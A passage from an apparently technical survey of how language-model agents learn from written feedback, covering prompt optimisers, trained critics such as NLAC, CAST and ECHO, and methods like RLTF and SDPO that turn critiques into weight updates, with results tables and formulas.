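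It is less clear how well the lessons transfer between models. In the original paper, prompts written for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. But *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) found that part of GEPA's gain on PUPA was specific to one model. On GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA's prompt beat the prompt from the paper's own, simpler optimiser, but on Qwen3.5-9B the same GEPA prompt scored 90.5% and the other scored 95.9%. The simpler optimiser also used 2.5 to 7.8 times fewer rollouts.

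### Does the content of the feedback matter?

An editing model might improve a text simply by trying its own ideas and keeping the best. To test this, researchers can remove the written feedback and leave the rest of the loop unchanged.

Feedback Descent's molecule experiments changed or removed the written feedback in three ways. The average score fell from 9.91 to 8.17 when the editor learned only whether each new molecule was better than the last. It fell to 7.81 when the reasons were shuffled between molecules, and to 8.13 when there was no feedback and the loop kept the best of many samples. The score was lower with shuffled reasons than with no feedback, so the editor must have been acting on what it read.

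These tests don't quite answer the question, because the better-or-worse signal left out the numerical score as well as the text. A single protein also accounts for almost half of the gap between full feedback and this signal. In a further test on three proteins, shuffling half of the reasons hurt performance less than shuffling a quarter did on two of the proteins, so the results must vary a lot between runs.

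*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested an editing model with and without written feedback on earlier attempts. The model rewrites a harness, the code that decides what a language model stores, looks up and sees. The tasks were to classify legal cases, symptoms and chemical reactions. When the editing model had only the scores and code of earlier harnesses, its new harnesses reached a median accuracy of 34.6%. Adding summaries of the attempts hardly changed this, at 34.9%, but access to the full records raised it to 50.0%. The full records probably helped because a summary can leave out the detail that explains a failure. The editing model can also learn from the records what the tasks look like, so the gain may not come from diagnosing errors alone.

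Two other studies found that the content of the feedback mattered much less. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) tested a method that never reads a failed attempt. It shows a model a few random examples of the task, asks for a prompt, and keeps whichever prompt scores best on validation tasks. With GPT-4.1 Mini, this matched GEPA's average of 61.1% across the six benchmarks, with 55% fewer rollouts. Each average comes from a single run. GEPA was 6 points better on HotpotQA and led on LiveBench-Math, while the simpler method did better on IFBench and PUPA.

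Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, put wrong answers into the feedback. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with invented operators. If feedback worked like a gradient, wrong answers should have made the prompt worse. The wrong answers caused no significant drop in accuracy on any task, although the study could reliably detect only large effects. Leaving the answers out did lower accuracy on the logic puzzles. Asking the model to improve the prompt without any data helped on the science questions and the arithmetic, but written feedback did better on the arithmetic.

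Melcer and colleagues think the revised prompts mostly contained general advice, such as reasoning step by step, which doesn't depend on any particular answer. One of their best prompts came from a critic's mistake. For a logic puzzle that gave no way to determine whether one person was honest, the critique wrongly stated that everyone was telling the truth. The next prompt instructed the model never to accept "unknown" too early. This bias against "unknown" raised accuracy because that answer was usually wrong.

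These results can be reconciled if the content of feedback matters most when it gives the editing model information it could not have inferred. The model can suggest careful reasoning without feedback, so a wrong answer key does little harm. But it needs a report from the evaluator to determine how an untested molecule will bind or which document a search missed. This would also explain why GEPA kept its lead on HotpotQA over a method that ignored failures.

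### New abilities or more reliable ones?

A better prompt or harness may let a model solve new tasks, or just make it succeed more often on tasks it could already solve. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested which happens by giving models up to 128 attempts at each task, before and after an optimiser like Meta-Harness revised the harness.

On LawBench, which asks for the criminal charges in a case, the revised harness raised the single-attempt success rate of a 20-billion-parameter model by 25 points. About 21 of those points came from tasks that the model had solved at least once in 64 attempts with the old harness. With the revised harness, the model solved seven tasks that it had never solved before, but it no longer solved four others. It scored 16 points higher than a 120-billion-parameter model using the old harness when each had one attempt per task, but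 4 points lower when each had 64.

More new successes appeared where the agent could gather information. One HotpotQA question was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The old harness repeated the question as its second search and never found the page on the producer, George Litto, in 128 attempts. The new harness searched for the name it had just found. It reached the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times.

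Such cases were rare among the hardest HotpotQA questions. With 128 attempts each, the model solved 70.7% of these questions using the old harness and 70.7% to 73.2% using the revised ones, while a larger model with the old harness solved 78.0%. The gains were larger on the hardest AppWorld tasks, where the share solved rose from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%. But the same model also reached 92.1% with the old harness when given more time to reason.

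## How are models trained to write useful critiques?

Most of the feedback loops described so far prompt an ordinary language model to act as the critic, without training it to write critiques. This often isn't good enough on long tasks. *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that even frontier models struggle to explain why an action may be wrong in a long conversation governed by many rules.

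Training a critic requires a target, and critiques have no answer key. For the agent that wasted its second test on the eight-part machine, a trainer could use one of three targets:

- **Imitation.** A stronger model writes "your second test repeated the first", and the critic learns to reproduce it.
- **Outcome prediction.** The critic forecasts how the attempt will end, and the trainer checks the forecast.
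- **Improvement.** The agent reads the critique and tries again, and the critic earns a reward if the new attempt goes well.

A critic trained to imitate a stronger model also copies its mistakes, and one trained to forecast can be right for the wrong reasons. A critic rewarded for improvement could give away the answer if it had access to it, so how useful a training target is depends on what information the critic is given.

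### Imitating a stronger model

In *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter critic called Agent-RRM. They collected attempts by several models at mathematics, search and tool-use questions. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, assessed each attempt by writing out its reasoning, a short critique and a score from 0 to 1. The researchers first trained Agent-RRM to reproduce 28,000 of these assessments, then trained it with GRPO on another 90,000 examples. Agent-RRM reads the question and the agent's attempt, including the tool results, but not the correct answer.

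In one example, the agent had to find an encyclopedia's figure for the force of a 1908 explosion and name the US nuclear test with the same yield. Its search results included both 15 megatons and 3.5 to 5 megatons. The agent assumed 5 megatons and named the wrong test. The critic pointed out that the agent had never opened the encyclopedia page. On its second attempt, the agent opened the page, found 15 megatons and answered correctly. The critic needed no privileged information to notice that the agent had guessed a fact it could have looked up.

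The experiments partly separate the critique from the score. Reagent-C gives the critique to an untrained Qwen3-8B, which then tries again. Reagent-R trains the model with GRPO and adds 0.3 times the critic's score to the outcome reward. Reagent-U uses the same reward and also trains on second attempts made after reading the critique. Reagent-R and Reagent-U work without the critic at test time. The table compares them with the untrained model and with training on the outcome reward alone.

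| Benchmark | Untrained | Reagent-C | Outcome reward only | Reagent-R | Reagent-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (general assistant tasks, text only) | 21.4% | 25.2% | 34.0% | 36.9% | 43.7% |
| WebWalkerQA (finding facts on websites) | 29.0% | 35.5% | 43.5% | 45.3% | 46.2% |
| xbench (web research) | 9.0% | 15.0% | 32.0% | 41.0% | 43.0% |
| HotpotQA | 52.0% | 61.0% | 65.8% | 67.9% | 68.1% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 46.7% | 56.7% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 60.0% |
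| Average of all 12 benchmarks | 43.4% | 49.1% | 52.3% | 55.9% | 58.1% |

On average, the critique added 5.7 points for the untrained model, the score added 3.6 during training, and adding the critique to training added another 2.2. The score's gain is the easiest of the three to attribute. Reagent-C gets a second attempt along with the critique, and it isn't compared with a model that retries without one, so some of its gain could come from the retry. Reagent-U trains on twice as many attempts per question as Reagent-R, so some of its lead could come from the extra training. Its lead on GAIA is seven questions out of 103.

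Reagent-U puts first and second attempts into the same GRPO group, although only the second attempts had a critique. A first attempt can therefore get a negative advantage because it had no critique. Feedback-Enriched Environments had a similar problem when guidance varied within a group.

The search benchmarks involve hidden state because the agent has to find out what the web pages contain. The tasks are moderately long, with at most 13 steps in training and 30 tool calls in testing.

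### When the teacher knows more than the critic

The conversations in CAST are longer, roughly 30 to 50 turns. A customer service agent must ask the customer what they want, and it can read the company's database only through tools. The critic checks each action before the agent carries it out, which matters for actions such as refunds that the agent cannot undo.

Saeidi and colleagues collected five attempts at each of 500 retail tasks. A team of prompted models then checked every action for unsupported assumptions, broken rules and wrong tools, and explained each verdict. These models could consult privileged information, such as the correct sequence of actions. The critic learned to reproduce their verdicts and explanations from the conversation so far, the proposed action and the rules.

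This can create the same gap as copying a teacher that sees the hidden state. Suppose the fault is in part 6, the agent has narrowed it to part 5 or 6, and it has no tests left. A teacher that knows the answer might reject "replace part 5". The critic sees the same evidence whichever part is faulty, so it would learn to reject the action half the time and to give reasons based on facts it can't see. CAST tries to avoid this by basing the verdict on whether the information available at that step supports the action. But according to the paper, privileged information also settles verdicts that are "often undecidable" from the critic's view, and a critic can't learn to give those verdicts reliably.

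The researchers let the agent revise actions that the critic rejected, then used the successful conversations for its supervised training. They measured reliability mainly by pass^4, the estimated chance that an agent succeeds on all four tries at a task. On retail tasks, the four-billion-parameter agent scored 16.5%, compared with 12.2% for ordinary training on successful attempts, a difference of about five tasks out of 114.

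Live feedback from CAST's critic had mixed effects. Keeping the critic at test time lowered the smaller agent's retail score from 16.5% to 9.6%. For an eight-billion-parameter agent, it lowered the retail score from 14.8% to 13.0% but raised the telecom score from 11.1% to 27.8%, a gain of three tasks out of 18. Telecom was not in the training data. CAST's tasks are close to the kind where critiques should matter most, but these results do not show that the critic reliably helps an agent.

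### Predicting the future in words

A critic can also learn from what happens next, without a stronger model to copy. In Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, or NLAC, one language model acts as both agent and critic under different prompts. Its critic learns in three steps:

1. The critic reads the history and the agent's latest action. It predicts in a few sentences what will happen up to the end of the task, judges whether the action was the best choice and, if not, suggests an improvement.
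2. The environment returns the next observation. A slowly updated copy of the model reads it, predicts the rest of the task from there, and writes a new assessment that combines the two.
3. Training makes the critic more likely to write this new assessment at step 1, before it can see the observation.

This is a text version of training a value function on its own next prediction. If $M_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, a_t)$ is the distribution of texts the critic might write, and $\mathcal{B}M_{\bar\theta}$ is the distribution of new assessments, training minimises

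$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\mathcal{B}M_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid h_t, a_t)\,\|\,M_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, a_t)\right).$$

This divergence is zero when the two distributions match. It becomes large if the critic gives a low probability to a future that often occurs, so the critic has to learn the range of possible futures.

That range matters when part of the state is hidden. Suppose the fault is in part 5 or 6, one test is left, and the agent replaces part 5 without using the test. A well-trained critic would predict success half the time and failure the other half. In the experiments, the critic wrote only one prediction per action, so it might approve the replacement if that prediction happened to be success. Several predictions would expose the risk. Hong and colleagues found one prediction sufficient for their tasks but note that less predictable environments may need more.

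After reading the critique, the model writes a revised action, and training makes the agent more likely to choose that action without a critique. In one game of 20 Questions, the agent knew the hidden object was a fruit that is not red and is often found in salads, and it was about to ask whether the fruit was green. The critique was that this would lead to a slow search through colours, and that the agent should ask about taste or size instead. The revised question was whether the fruit is common in fruit salad, which is a better question when the hidden object is "raisin".

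Another example comes from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. A customer wanted "a couple of exchanges", but the rules allowed only one change to the order. The critique predicted that a second change would fail, so the agent asked about other changes before making the first.

The table shows success rates on 500 test cases for each task, averaged over three training runs. The agents trained on retail conversations but not on airline ones. "Ranking" keeps the trained critic but uses it only to pick the best of four sampled actions.

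| Method | 7B, 20 Questions | 7B, retail | 7B, airline | 32B, 20 Questions | 32B, retail | 32B, airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 17.2% | 31% | 14% | 24.0% | 52% | 41% |
| GRPO | 18.4% | 32% | 11% | 25.6% | 49% | 39% |
| Ranking | 24.2% | 29% | 19% | 31.4% | 51% | 36% |
| NLAC | 26.0% | 42% | 22% | 32.1% | 56% | 43% |

NLAC's largest gain was on retail tasks with the smaller model. Ranking, which discards the written suggestions, did worse than PPO there, which is good evidence that the suggestions helped. On 20 Questions, ranking did nearly as well as NLAC, so most of the gain came from judging which questions were good. With the larger model, NLAC led PPO by only 4 points on retail tasks and 2 on airline tasks. On single-step mathematics problems, where there is no future to predict, the larger model did slightly worse with NLAC than with PPO.

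The experiments do not show how much the critic's training contributed, because no version used the same loop with an untrained critic. One version replaced the critiques with the text of four earlier rollouts, and the smaller model then scored 12.4% on 20 Questions and 24% on retail. Short predictions were more useful than the raw rollout text, but an untrained critic might also write useful predictions.

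The critic's input contains only the agent's own history, while the next observation and the final score are used to create the training target. With reasoning models, the reasoning behind the target often mentions these later facts, so the method has the model rewrite that reasoning as though it had inferred them. This could teach the critic to present claims as inferences when the evidence does not support them.

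Hong and colleagues prove that the method converges to the best policy, but the proof depends heavily on two assumptions. Combining an observation with a predicted future must correspond exactly to adding up features inside the model, and the revised action must never be worse than the original. In practice, every training run eventually collapsed to a score of 0 as the model lost its ability to follow the critic's instructions, so they stopped training before that point. Penalising drift from the original model prevented the collapse, but the longer training this allowed brought little further improvement.

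Both 20 Questions and τ-bench have hidden state and reward good questions, so NLAC is among the most relevant results here. It provides less evidence about long tasks, since 20 Questions ends after 20 turns, while a coding task may take hundreds.

### Can outcome labels teach a model to find faulty steps?

Fan, Cong and colleagues argue in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) that a model can learn to find faulty steps using only labels for whole attempts. In their method, TIPS, a model reads a problem and a finished attempt, reasons in writing, marks each step as valid or invalid, and then judges whether the whole attempt is correct. The reward depends only on this final judgement. The training algorithm, GRPO, gives every token in a response the same advantage, so if careful checking leads to better final judgements, training reinforces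 the checking too.

The paper supports this with a bound. Let $D$ be the true outcome, $Y$ the true validity of each step, $Z$ the written reasoning, and $R$ the model's internal representation of the attempt before it starts reasoning. If the model's final judgement is wrong with probability $P_e$, then

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R).$$

The left side measures how much information the written reasoning contains about the steps. Suppose half the mathematics solutions in a set are correct, the model can't tell which ones before reasoning, and its final judgement is wrong 5% of the time. If a solution is correct exactly when all its steps are valid, the bound is 1 − 0.29 − 0 = 0.71 bits.

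The bound depends on three conditions:

- The outcome must not be obvious before the model reasons.
- Training must make the final judgements accurate.
- The validity of the steps must largely determine the outcome.

These conditions can easily fail in the eight-part machine example. If the record ends with "machine works", the model can read the outcome from that line without checking anything. If the record omits that line, the agent may have run two good tests and then guessed between the two remaining parts. All its steps are reasonable, but the guess has an even chance of being right, so the last term is a full bit and the bound guarantees nothing.

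Even when the conditions hold, the bound does not show that the model can locate a mistake, because reasoning that contained only the verdict "there is an error somewhere" could provide the same 0.71 bits about the steps. The case for TIPS therefore depends on its experiments.

On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematics solution, TIPS raised a four-billion-parameter reasoning model's F1 score from 60.3 to 85.2 after training on 3,200 labelled solutions. The best existing process reward model in the comparison, with 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3. In a test with a similar model that does not reason at length by default, nearly all of the gain depended on written reasoning. TIPS added 13.9 points when the model wrote out its reasoning and 0.7 when it output only labels.

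During training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got better at judging whole solutions, but its score on ProcessBench, which tests judgements of individual steps, peaked early and then fell. A version of the model with more training in step-by-step reasoning kept its gains on both. Fan and colleagues infer that the weaker model learned a shortcut to correct final judgements.

On agent tasks, the gains were much smaller. The same four-billion-parameter reasoning model found the first error in 49.1% of agent rollouts after training, up from 43.7%. Two other models gained 2.5 and 4.5 points. The researchers point out that agents often fail because they omitted an action or gathered too little evidence, so there may be no plainly invalid step to find. Hidden state makes both failures more common. The model is given the agent's rollout but no correct answer, so it may also be unable to identify what the agent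 should have looked for.

### Sparse outcomes from real users

TIPS needs a correct outcome label for every attempt, and agents working for real users rarely get one. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 38,241 conversations with a coding agent and split them into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the agent's report that it had finished. Their main outcome measure was code survival, the share of the agent's new or changed lines that remained in the final version the project accepted. Only about 4% of segments had this label.

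To use the rest, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model mark each segment against a rubric of 24 features, such as misunderstanding the user's intent, too little testing, or a request to undo the work. o3 was given the user's reply, if there was one, but not the outcome. They then trained a smaller model to predict the rubric features for every segment, and code survival where a label existed. They call this model a critic, although it outputs flags and a probability of success instead of written advice.

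The user's later replies serve as privileged information in training, since a complaint can reveal a wish that the agent failed to discover. The trained model is given only the record of the segment, so it has to learn which signs in the agent's work tend to precede a complaint.

The researchers tested the model on SWE-bench, a set of software problems with test suites. They used problems on which some of eight attempts had succeeded and others had failed. An attempt chosen at random succeeded 57.9% of the time. The model's top choice succeeded 73.8% of the time, compared with 63.6% without the rubric and 45.6% for a model trained only on benchmark problems.

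The gain from the rubric may be smaller than this suggests. The eight attempts came from two Claude models, four each from Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When all the attempts came from one model, the gain over random choice was only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. Part of the larger gain may therefore come from recognising which model made each attempt. The rubric did make the scores more consistent, since the model trained without it gained 7.0 points on Sonnet's attempts but lost 8.1 on Opus's.

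Wang and colleagues also report that accepting the first attempt that scored above 0.5 gained 17.7 points over random choice and took only 1.35 attempts on average. The 17.7-point gain calls for caution, because the model trained only on benchmark problems gained 12.9 points in the same test despite ranking attempts worse than chance.

Using the scores to improve an agent has had little effect so far. Supervised training on the segments with the highest scores raised success on SWE-bench from 46.6% to 47.8%, a gain of six problems out of 500. Training on segments whose code had all survived raised it to 50.4%. This work is unusual because its data come from long tasks with real hidden state. However, the model reads at most 64,000 tokens and drops the beginning of longer records, so it may miss early evidence that explains a later mistake.

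### Rewarding critiques that help the next attempt

Accurate predictions don't always make useful advice. The trainer can target usefulness directly by letting the agent act on a critique and observing the result. *No More Stale Feedback* does this with ECHO, a method that trains the critic and the agent together. Earlier methods often trained them in turn. For instance, *Echoes of Understanding* (2025) paired an agent with a specialised critic and trained the agent to use its critiques.

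If a critic stops learning, its advice may become outdated as the agent changes. An agent that never tests the machine needs to be told to run tests. Once it tests every time, that advice is useless, and it needs a critic that notices when tests overlap. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a shift of this kind when they diagnosed failed attempts from early, middle and late in training. ECHO's critiques changed to match. On WebShop, the share that gave only general guidance fell from 62% to 9%, while the share that identified a precise error rose from 13% to 42%.

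Each round of training works as follows:

1. The agent makes one attempt, which receives a score $s_o$.
2. The critic reads the attempt and the score, and writes eight critiques.
3. The agent makes eight new attempts at the same task, each with one of the critiques added to the task description.
4. GRPO compares the new attempts to update the agent, and compares the critiques to update the critic.

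If the attempt that follows a critique scores $s_r$, the critic's reward is

$$g = \ln\frac{1 - s_o + 0.1}{1 - s_r + 0.1}.$$

The logarithm gives a larger reward for improving an attempt that is already good. Going from 0.9 to 0.95 gives a reward of 0.29, while going from 0.1 to 0.15 gives 0.05. But all eight critiques concern the same first attempt. $s_o$ therefore adds the same constant to each reward and GRPO removes it, so in effect the critic learns from the score of the new attempt rather than the improvement. If scores can only be 0 or 1, the logarithm makes no difference. Each critique also gets only one new attempt, so a good critique can be penalised because of bad luck.

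The table shows scores for two agents, each with a critic that started from the same model. ALFWorld and SciWorld are the household and science simulations described earlier, and DeepSearch tests multi-step searches.

| Agent and method | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, ECHO with frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
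| Qwen3-4B, ECHO | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 83.6 | 89.5 | 81.2 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ECHO with frozen critic | 85.0 | 92.5 | 72.2 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ECHO | 90.0 | 93.8 | 85.6 | 46.8 |

ECHO beat GRPO in all eight comparisons, by 3.7 to 14 points, and training took 11% to 25% longer. With a frozen critic, each agent averaged about a point less than with GRPO, mainly because of large losses on SciWorld, so training with bad critiques can evidently be worse than training with none.

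These results are weaker evidence for staleness itself, because the frozen critic appears to have kept its original weights throughout and so had never been trained to write critiques. A more direct test would train a critic alongside an early version of the agent, then use it with a later version. The best support for staleness comes from WebShop, where the frozen critic could look strong early in training before progress slowed.

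Retrying with a critique improved the agent's scores more than retrying without one. Late in training on WebShop, a new attempt with a critique scored 7.5 points higher than the first attempt on average, while a new attempt without one scored 0.2 points higher. On SciWorld, the gains were 3.8 and 0.3 points.

Part of this benefit could come from critiques that reveal facts about the hidden state rather than improve the agent's strategy. ECHO's critic does not see the correct answer, but it sees the score and everything the agent observed on its first attempt. If the agent found a mug in the third drawer, the critic could mention the drawer, and the agent would not have to search for the mug on its next attempt. To limit this, Li and colleagues tell the critic to give at most two general suggestions and not to mention details of the attempt, but they did not test how well it follows these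 instructions. The problem affects the benchmark scores less if the agent receives no critiques in the final tests, as the paper's use of the official test procedures suggests.

ECHO's four environments all hide part of their state, though their tasks are much shorter than a long coding job. *CAFE* (2026) also keeps training its critic, in this case for search agents, and uses one model as both agent and critic. The agent learns when to ask for feedback by comparing what happens with and without it. The critic learns from pairs of better and worse feedback drawn from the agent's latest rollouts. Both pieces of feedback in a pair follow the same opening steps of a search, so neither can look better because of a stronger start.

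## How does written feedback become a change in the model's weights?

A critique in the prompt helps only the attempt that follows it. Users want a good first attempt, and a deployed agent may have no critic, so a trainer has to turn the critique into a change in the weights.

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reliably turn written feedback into a change in the model's weights. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, had a model answer a question, read a critique and answer again, and they rewarded both answers. The model learned to use critiques, but on most tasks its first answers ended up only about as good as those of a model trained without them.

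The table lists four other ways to train on a critique.

| Route | What the model reads | What it learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Training on revisions | The task | The new attempt it wrote after reading the critique |
| Predicting critiques | The task and its finished attempt | The critique |
| Conditioning on feedback | The task and a piece of feedback | An attempt that earned that feedback |
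| Matching predictions | The task and its original attempt so far | The probabilities it gave each next token when the critique was also in its prompt |

### Training on revised attempts

In the simplest version, the model revises its attempts after reading critiques, and the trainer keeps the correct revisions. Supervised training then teaches the model to write them from the task alone. RLTF-SD, the first of two methods from Song and colleagues, also learns from revisions that fail. For a task $x_0$ and a revision $y_1$, it moves the weights along

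$$\left(R(y_1) - \bar R_0\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_0),$$

where $R(y_1)$ is the revision's reward and $\bar R_0$ is the average reward of the group's first attempts.

Subtracting the average reward of the revisions is more usual, but it would remove the learning signal when good critiques make every revision succeed. Suppose one of eight first attempts succeeds and all eight revisions do. Subtracting the revisions' average would give each revision an advantage of zero. Subtracting the first attempts' average instead gives each an advantage of 7/8, so the model learns from all of them.

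The formula is biased because the model wrote the revisions with a critique in its prompt, so they are not a fair sample of what it would write without one. An unbiased version would multiply each update by the revision's probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. This ratio is a product over tokens, so it varies greatly. If each of 100 tokens is 10% less likely without the critique, the ratio is about 0.00003. Song and colleagues found training unstable even when they clipped the ratio, so they left the ratio out.

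The bias could do harm if critiques reveal the hidden state. On the eight-part machine, critiques that named the faulty part would teach the agent to guess, as copying a teacher who sees the fault does. Including the omitted ratio would correct for this on average.

*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's revised answers where GRPO provides no training signal. After ordinary training, the model failed all four tries at 29% of its training questions. Given a step-by-step critique, it produced a correct revision for 55% of these questions. When told only that its answer was wrong, it did so for 7%, and adding the correct final answer didn't raise that figure.

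Critique-GRPO generates revisions only when every first attempt in a group fails. It then adds a few revisions to the group, prioritizing correct ones. If one correct revision joins eight failures, the group's mean reward is 1/9. The revision gets an advantage of +0.89 and each failure gets −0.11 (this variant doesn't divide by the standard deviation). Critique-GRPO also gives extra weight to tokens in a revision that the model would have been unlikely to write unaided.

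Across eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general reasoning, Critique-GRPO averaged 47.1% with Qwen2.5-7B and 68.3% with Qwen3-8B. The better of two GRPO variants averaged 42.7% and 64.5% with the same models. The gain doesn't seem to require a stronger critic, since Qwen3-8B reached 68.1% with its own critiques.

How much the content of the critiques contributed is less clear. With Qwen2.5-7B, critiques that stated only that the answer was wrong gave 44.6%, nearly half of the gain. In a separate breakdown, adding critiques and one random revision to GRPO gained 0.6 points, preferring correct revisions gained 0.7, and giving extra weight to unlikely tokens gained 3.1. About 70% of that last gain came from one benchmark, AMC 2023, where the score rose by seven problems out of 40.

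### Predicting the critique

The second method from Song and colleagues, RLTF-FM, has the model predict the critique of its own attempt. It maximises

$$J(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y)\right],$$

where $J$ is the expected reward over both answers, $c$ is the critique of attempt $y$ at task $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra task. Every critique provides a signal, even if all the attempts fail. The one-bit limit on rewards doesn't apply, because the model also learns to predict text that it has observed.

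Learning to predict critiques could improve the attempts, even though the second term doesn't train the model to act on them. To predict "your second test repeated the first", a model has to keep track of which parts the first test cleared, and it needs the same information to choose a good test.

Song and colleagues make a similar argument mathematically. If an untrained model succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$, reliably estimating even one component of the reward gradient takes about $1/\varepsilon$ rollouts. That gradient may also leave much of the model's internal representation almost unchanged, but predicting sufficiently varied critiques can train those parts. The analysis assumes a simplified model and a fixed set of rollouts, so it shows how the method could help early in training but not how much.

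Their experiments used critiques from Qwen3-235B to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the quality of first answers, without critiques. The three puzzles involve identifying liars, finding the distance from each cell in a grid of zeros and ones to the nearest zero, and finding the shortest path. For the mathematics tests, the name in brackets is the training set. Language models graded the writing from 1 to 10.

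| Test | Untrained | GRPO, one answer | GRPO, two answers | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
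| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Both methods add a term to two-answer training, so the two-answer column is the fairest comparison. The gains are very large on two puzzles and modest on mathematics, amounting to at most two of the 30 problems on AIME. Two-answer training generally doesn't help first answers, but on Binary Matrix it reached 95.0% on its own.

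Changing the weights mattered on the Knights and Knaves puzzles. Feedback Descent, which revises text without changing the weights, scored 5.5% on them, no better than the untrained model. It did much better on stories, scoring 8.25.

Some of the improvement may come from knowledge passed on by the critic, which is about 30 times the size of the model it taught. When Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with a sentence saying only whether the previous answer was correct, RLTF-SD did worse on both tasks they tried. The content of the critiques therefore mattered, but this test can't show whether they helped by diagnosing the mistake or by supplying facts the smaller model didn't know.

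RLTF-FM also gives the model some ability to critique its own answers. When the model critiqued and revised its answers over several rounds, its accuracy rose and then levelled off.

### Asking for good feedback

In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) collect a model's attempts and the feedback on each one. They then put the feedback in front of the task and train the model to write the attempt that received it. When the trained model is used, the prompt asks for an attempt that will earn praise, such as a comment that the code is correct, efficient and compact. They call the trained model a feedback-conditional policy.

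By Bayes' rule, the ideal policy of this kind gives attempt $o$ at task $x$ the probability

$$P(o \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, o),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $p(c \mid x, o)$ is the chance that the attempt earns feedback $c$. Suppose a model writes a correct but slow program 60% of the time, a fast but wrong one 30% of the time, and a correct and fast one 10% of the time. An evaluator calls the last kind "correct and fast" with probability 0.9, and makes the same comment about each of the others with probability 0.05. A model asked to earn that comment would write the good program 67% of the time.

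The method doesn't need scores, and it doesn't need good feedback to be separated from bad. Even an attempt that earned mixed feedback is useful, because the model can learn what "correct" means from one program and what "fast" means from another. In a second stage, the model is asked for attempts that would earn praise, an evaluator comments on them, and the model trains on the new pairs of attempts and comments. Luo and colleagues found in pilot experiments that the method matched or beat GRPO.

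Asking for success still works less well than choosing the best action when luck affects the outcome. Suppose two parts of the machine could be faulty, and the agent has one test left and is equally likely to use it or to replace a part immediately. Testing always leads to success, while replacing a part immediately succeeds half the time. An agent asked for "the machine works" would therefore test with probability 2/3, although it should always test. Repeating the second stage would raise this probability to 4/5 after a second round and 8/9 after a third.

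In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) point out another limit of these policies, which is that they treat feedback as a goal and so don't use a critique of a failed attempt to find the step that went wrong. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that training models on whole critiques keeps the most information, but warns that the models may learn to follow critiques that are wrong.

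### Matching predictions made with the feedback in view

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues introduced in January 2026, uses feedback to judge every token of the original attempt. It relies on the fact that a model can often recognise a mistake after reading an error message. The same model acts as both a student, which sees only the task, and a self-teacher, which also sees the feedback. Training makes the student's predictions more like the self-teacher's.

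Each step of the algorithm works as follows:

1. The student makes a group of attempts at a task, as in GRPO.
2. The environment returns feedback $f$ on each attempt, such as an error message or a list of failed tests.
3. The trainer builds a second prompt with the task, the feedback and, if another attempt in the group succeeded, that attempt as a sample solution. It ends with an instruction to solve the task correctly.
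4. The self-teacher reads the second prompt followed by the original attempt. It doesn't write anything new. At each position, the trainer records the probabilities it gives to the possible next tokens.
5. The trainer updates the weights to bring the student's probabilities closer to these.

For an attempt $y$ at task $x$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \mathrm{stopgrad}\left[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\right]\right).$$

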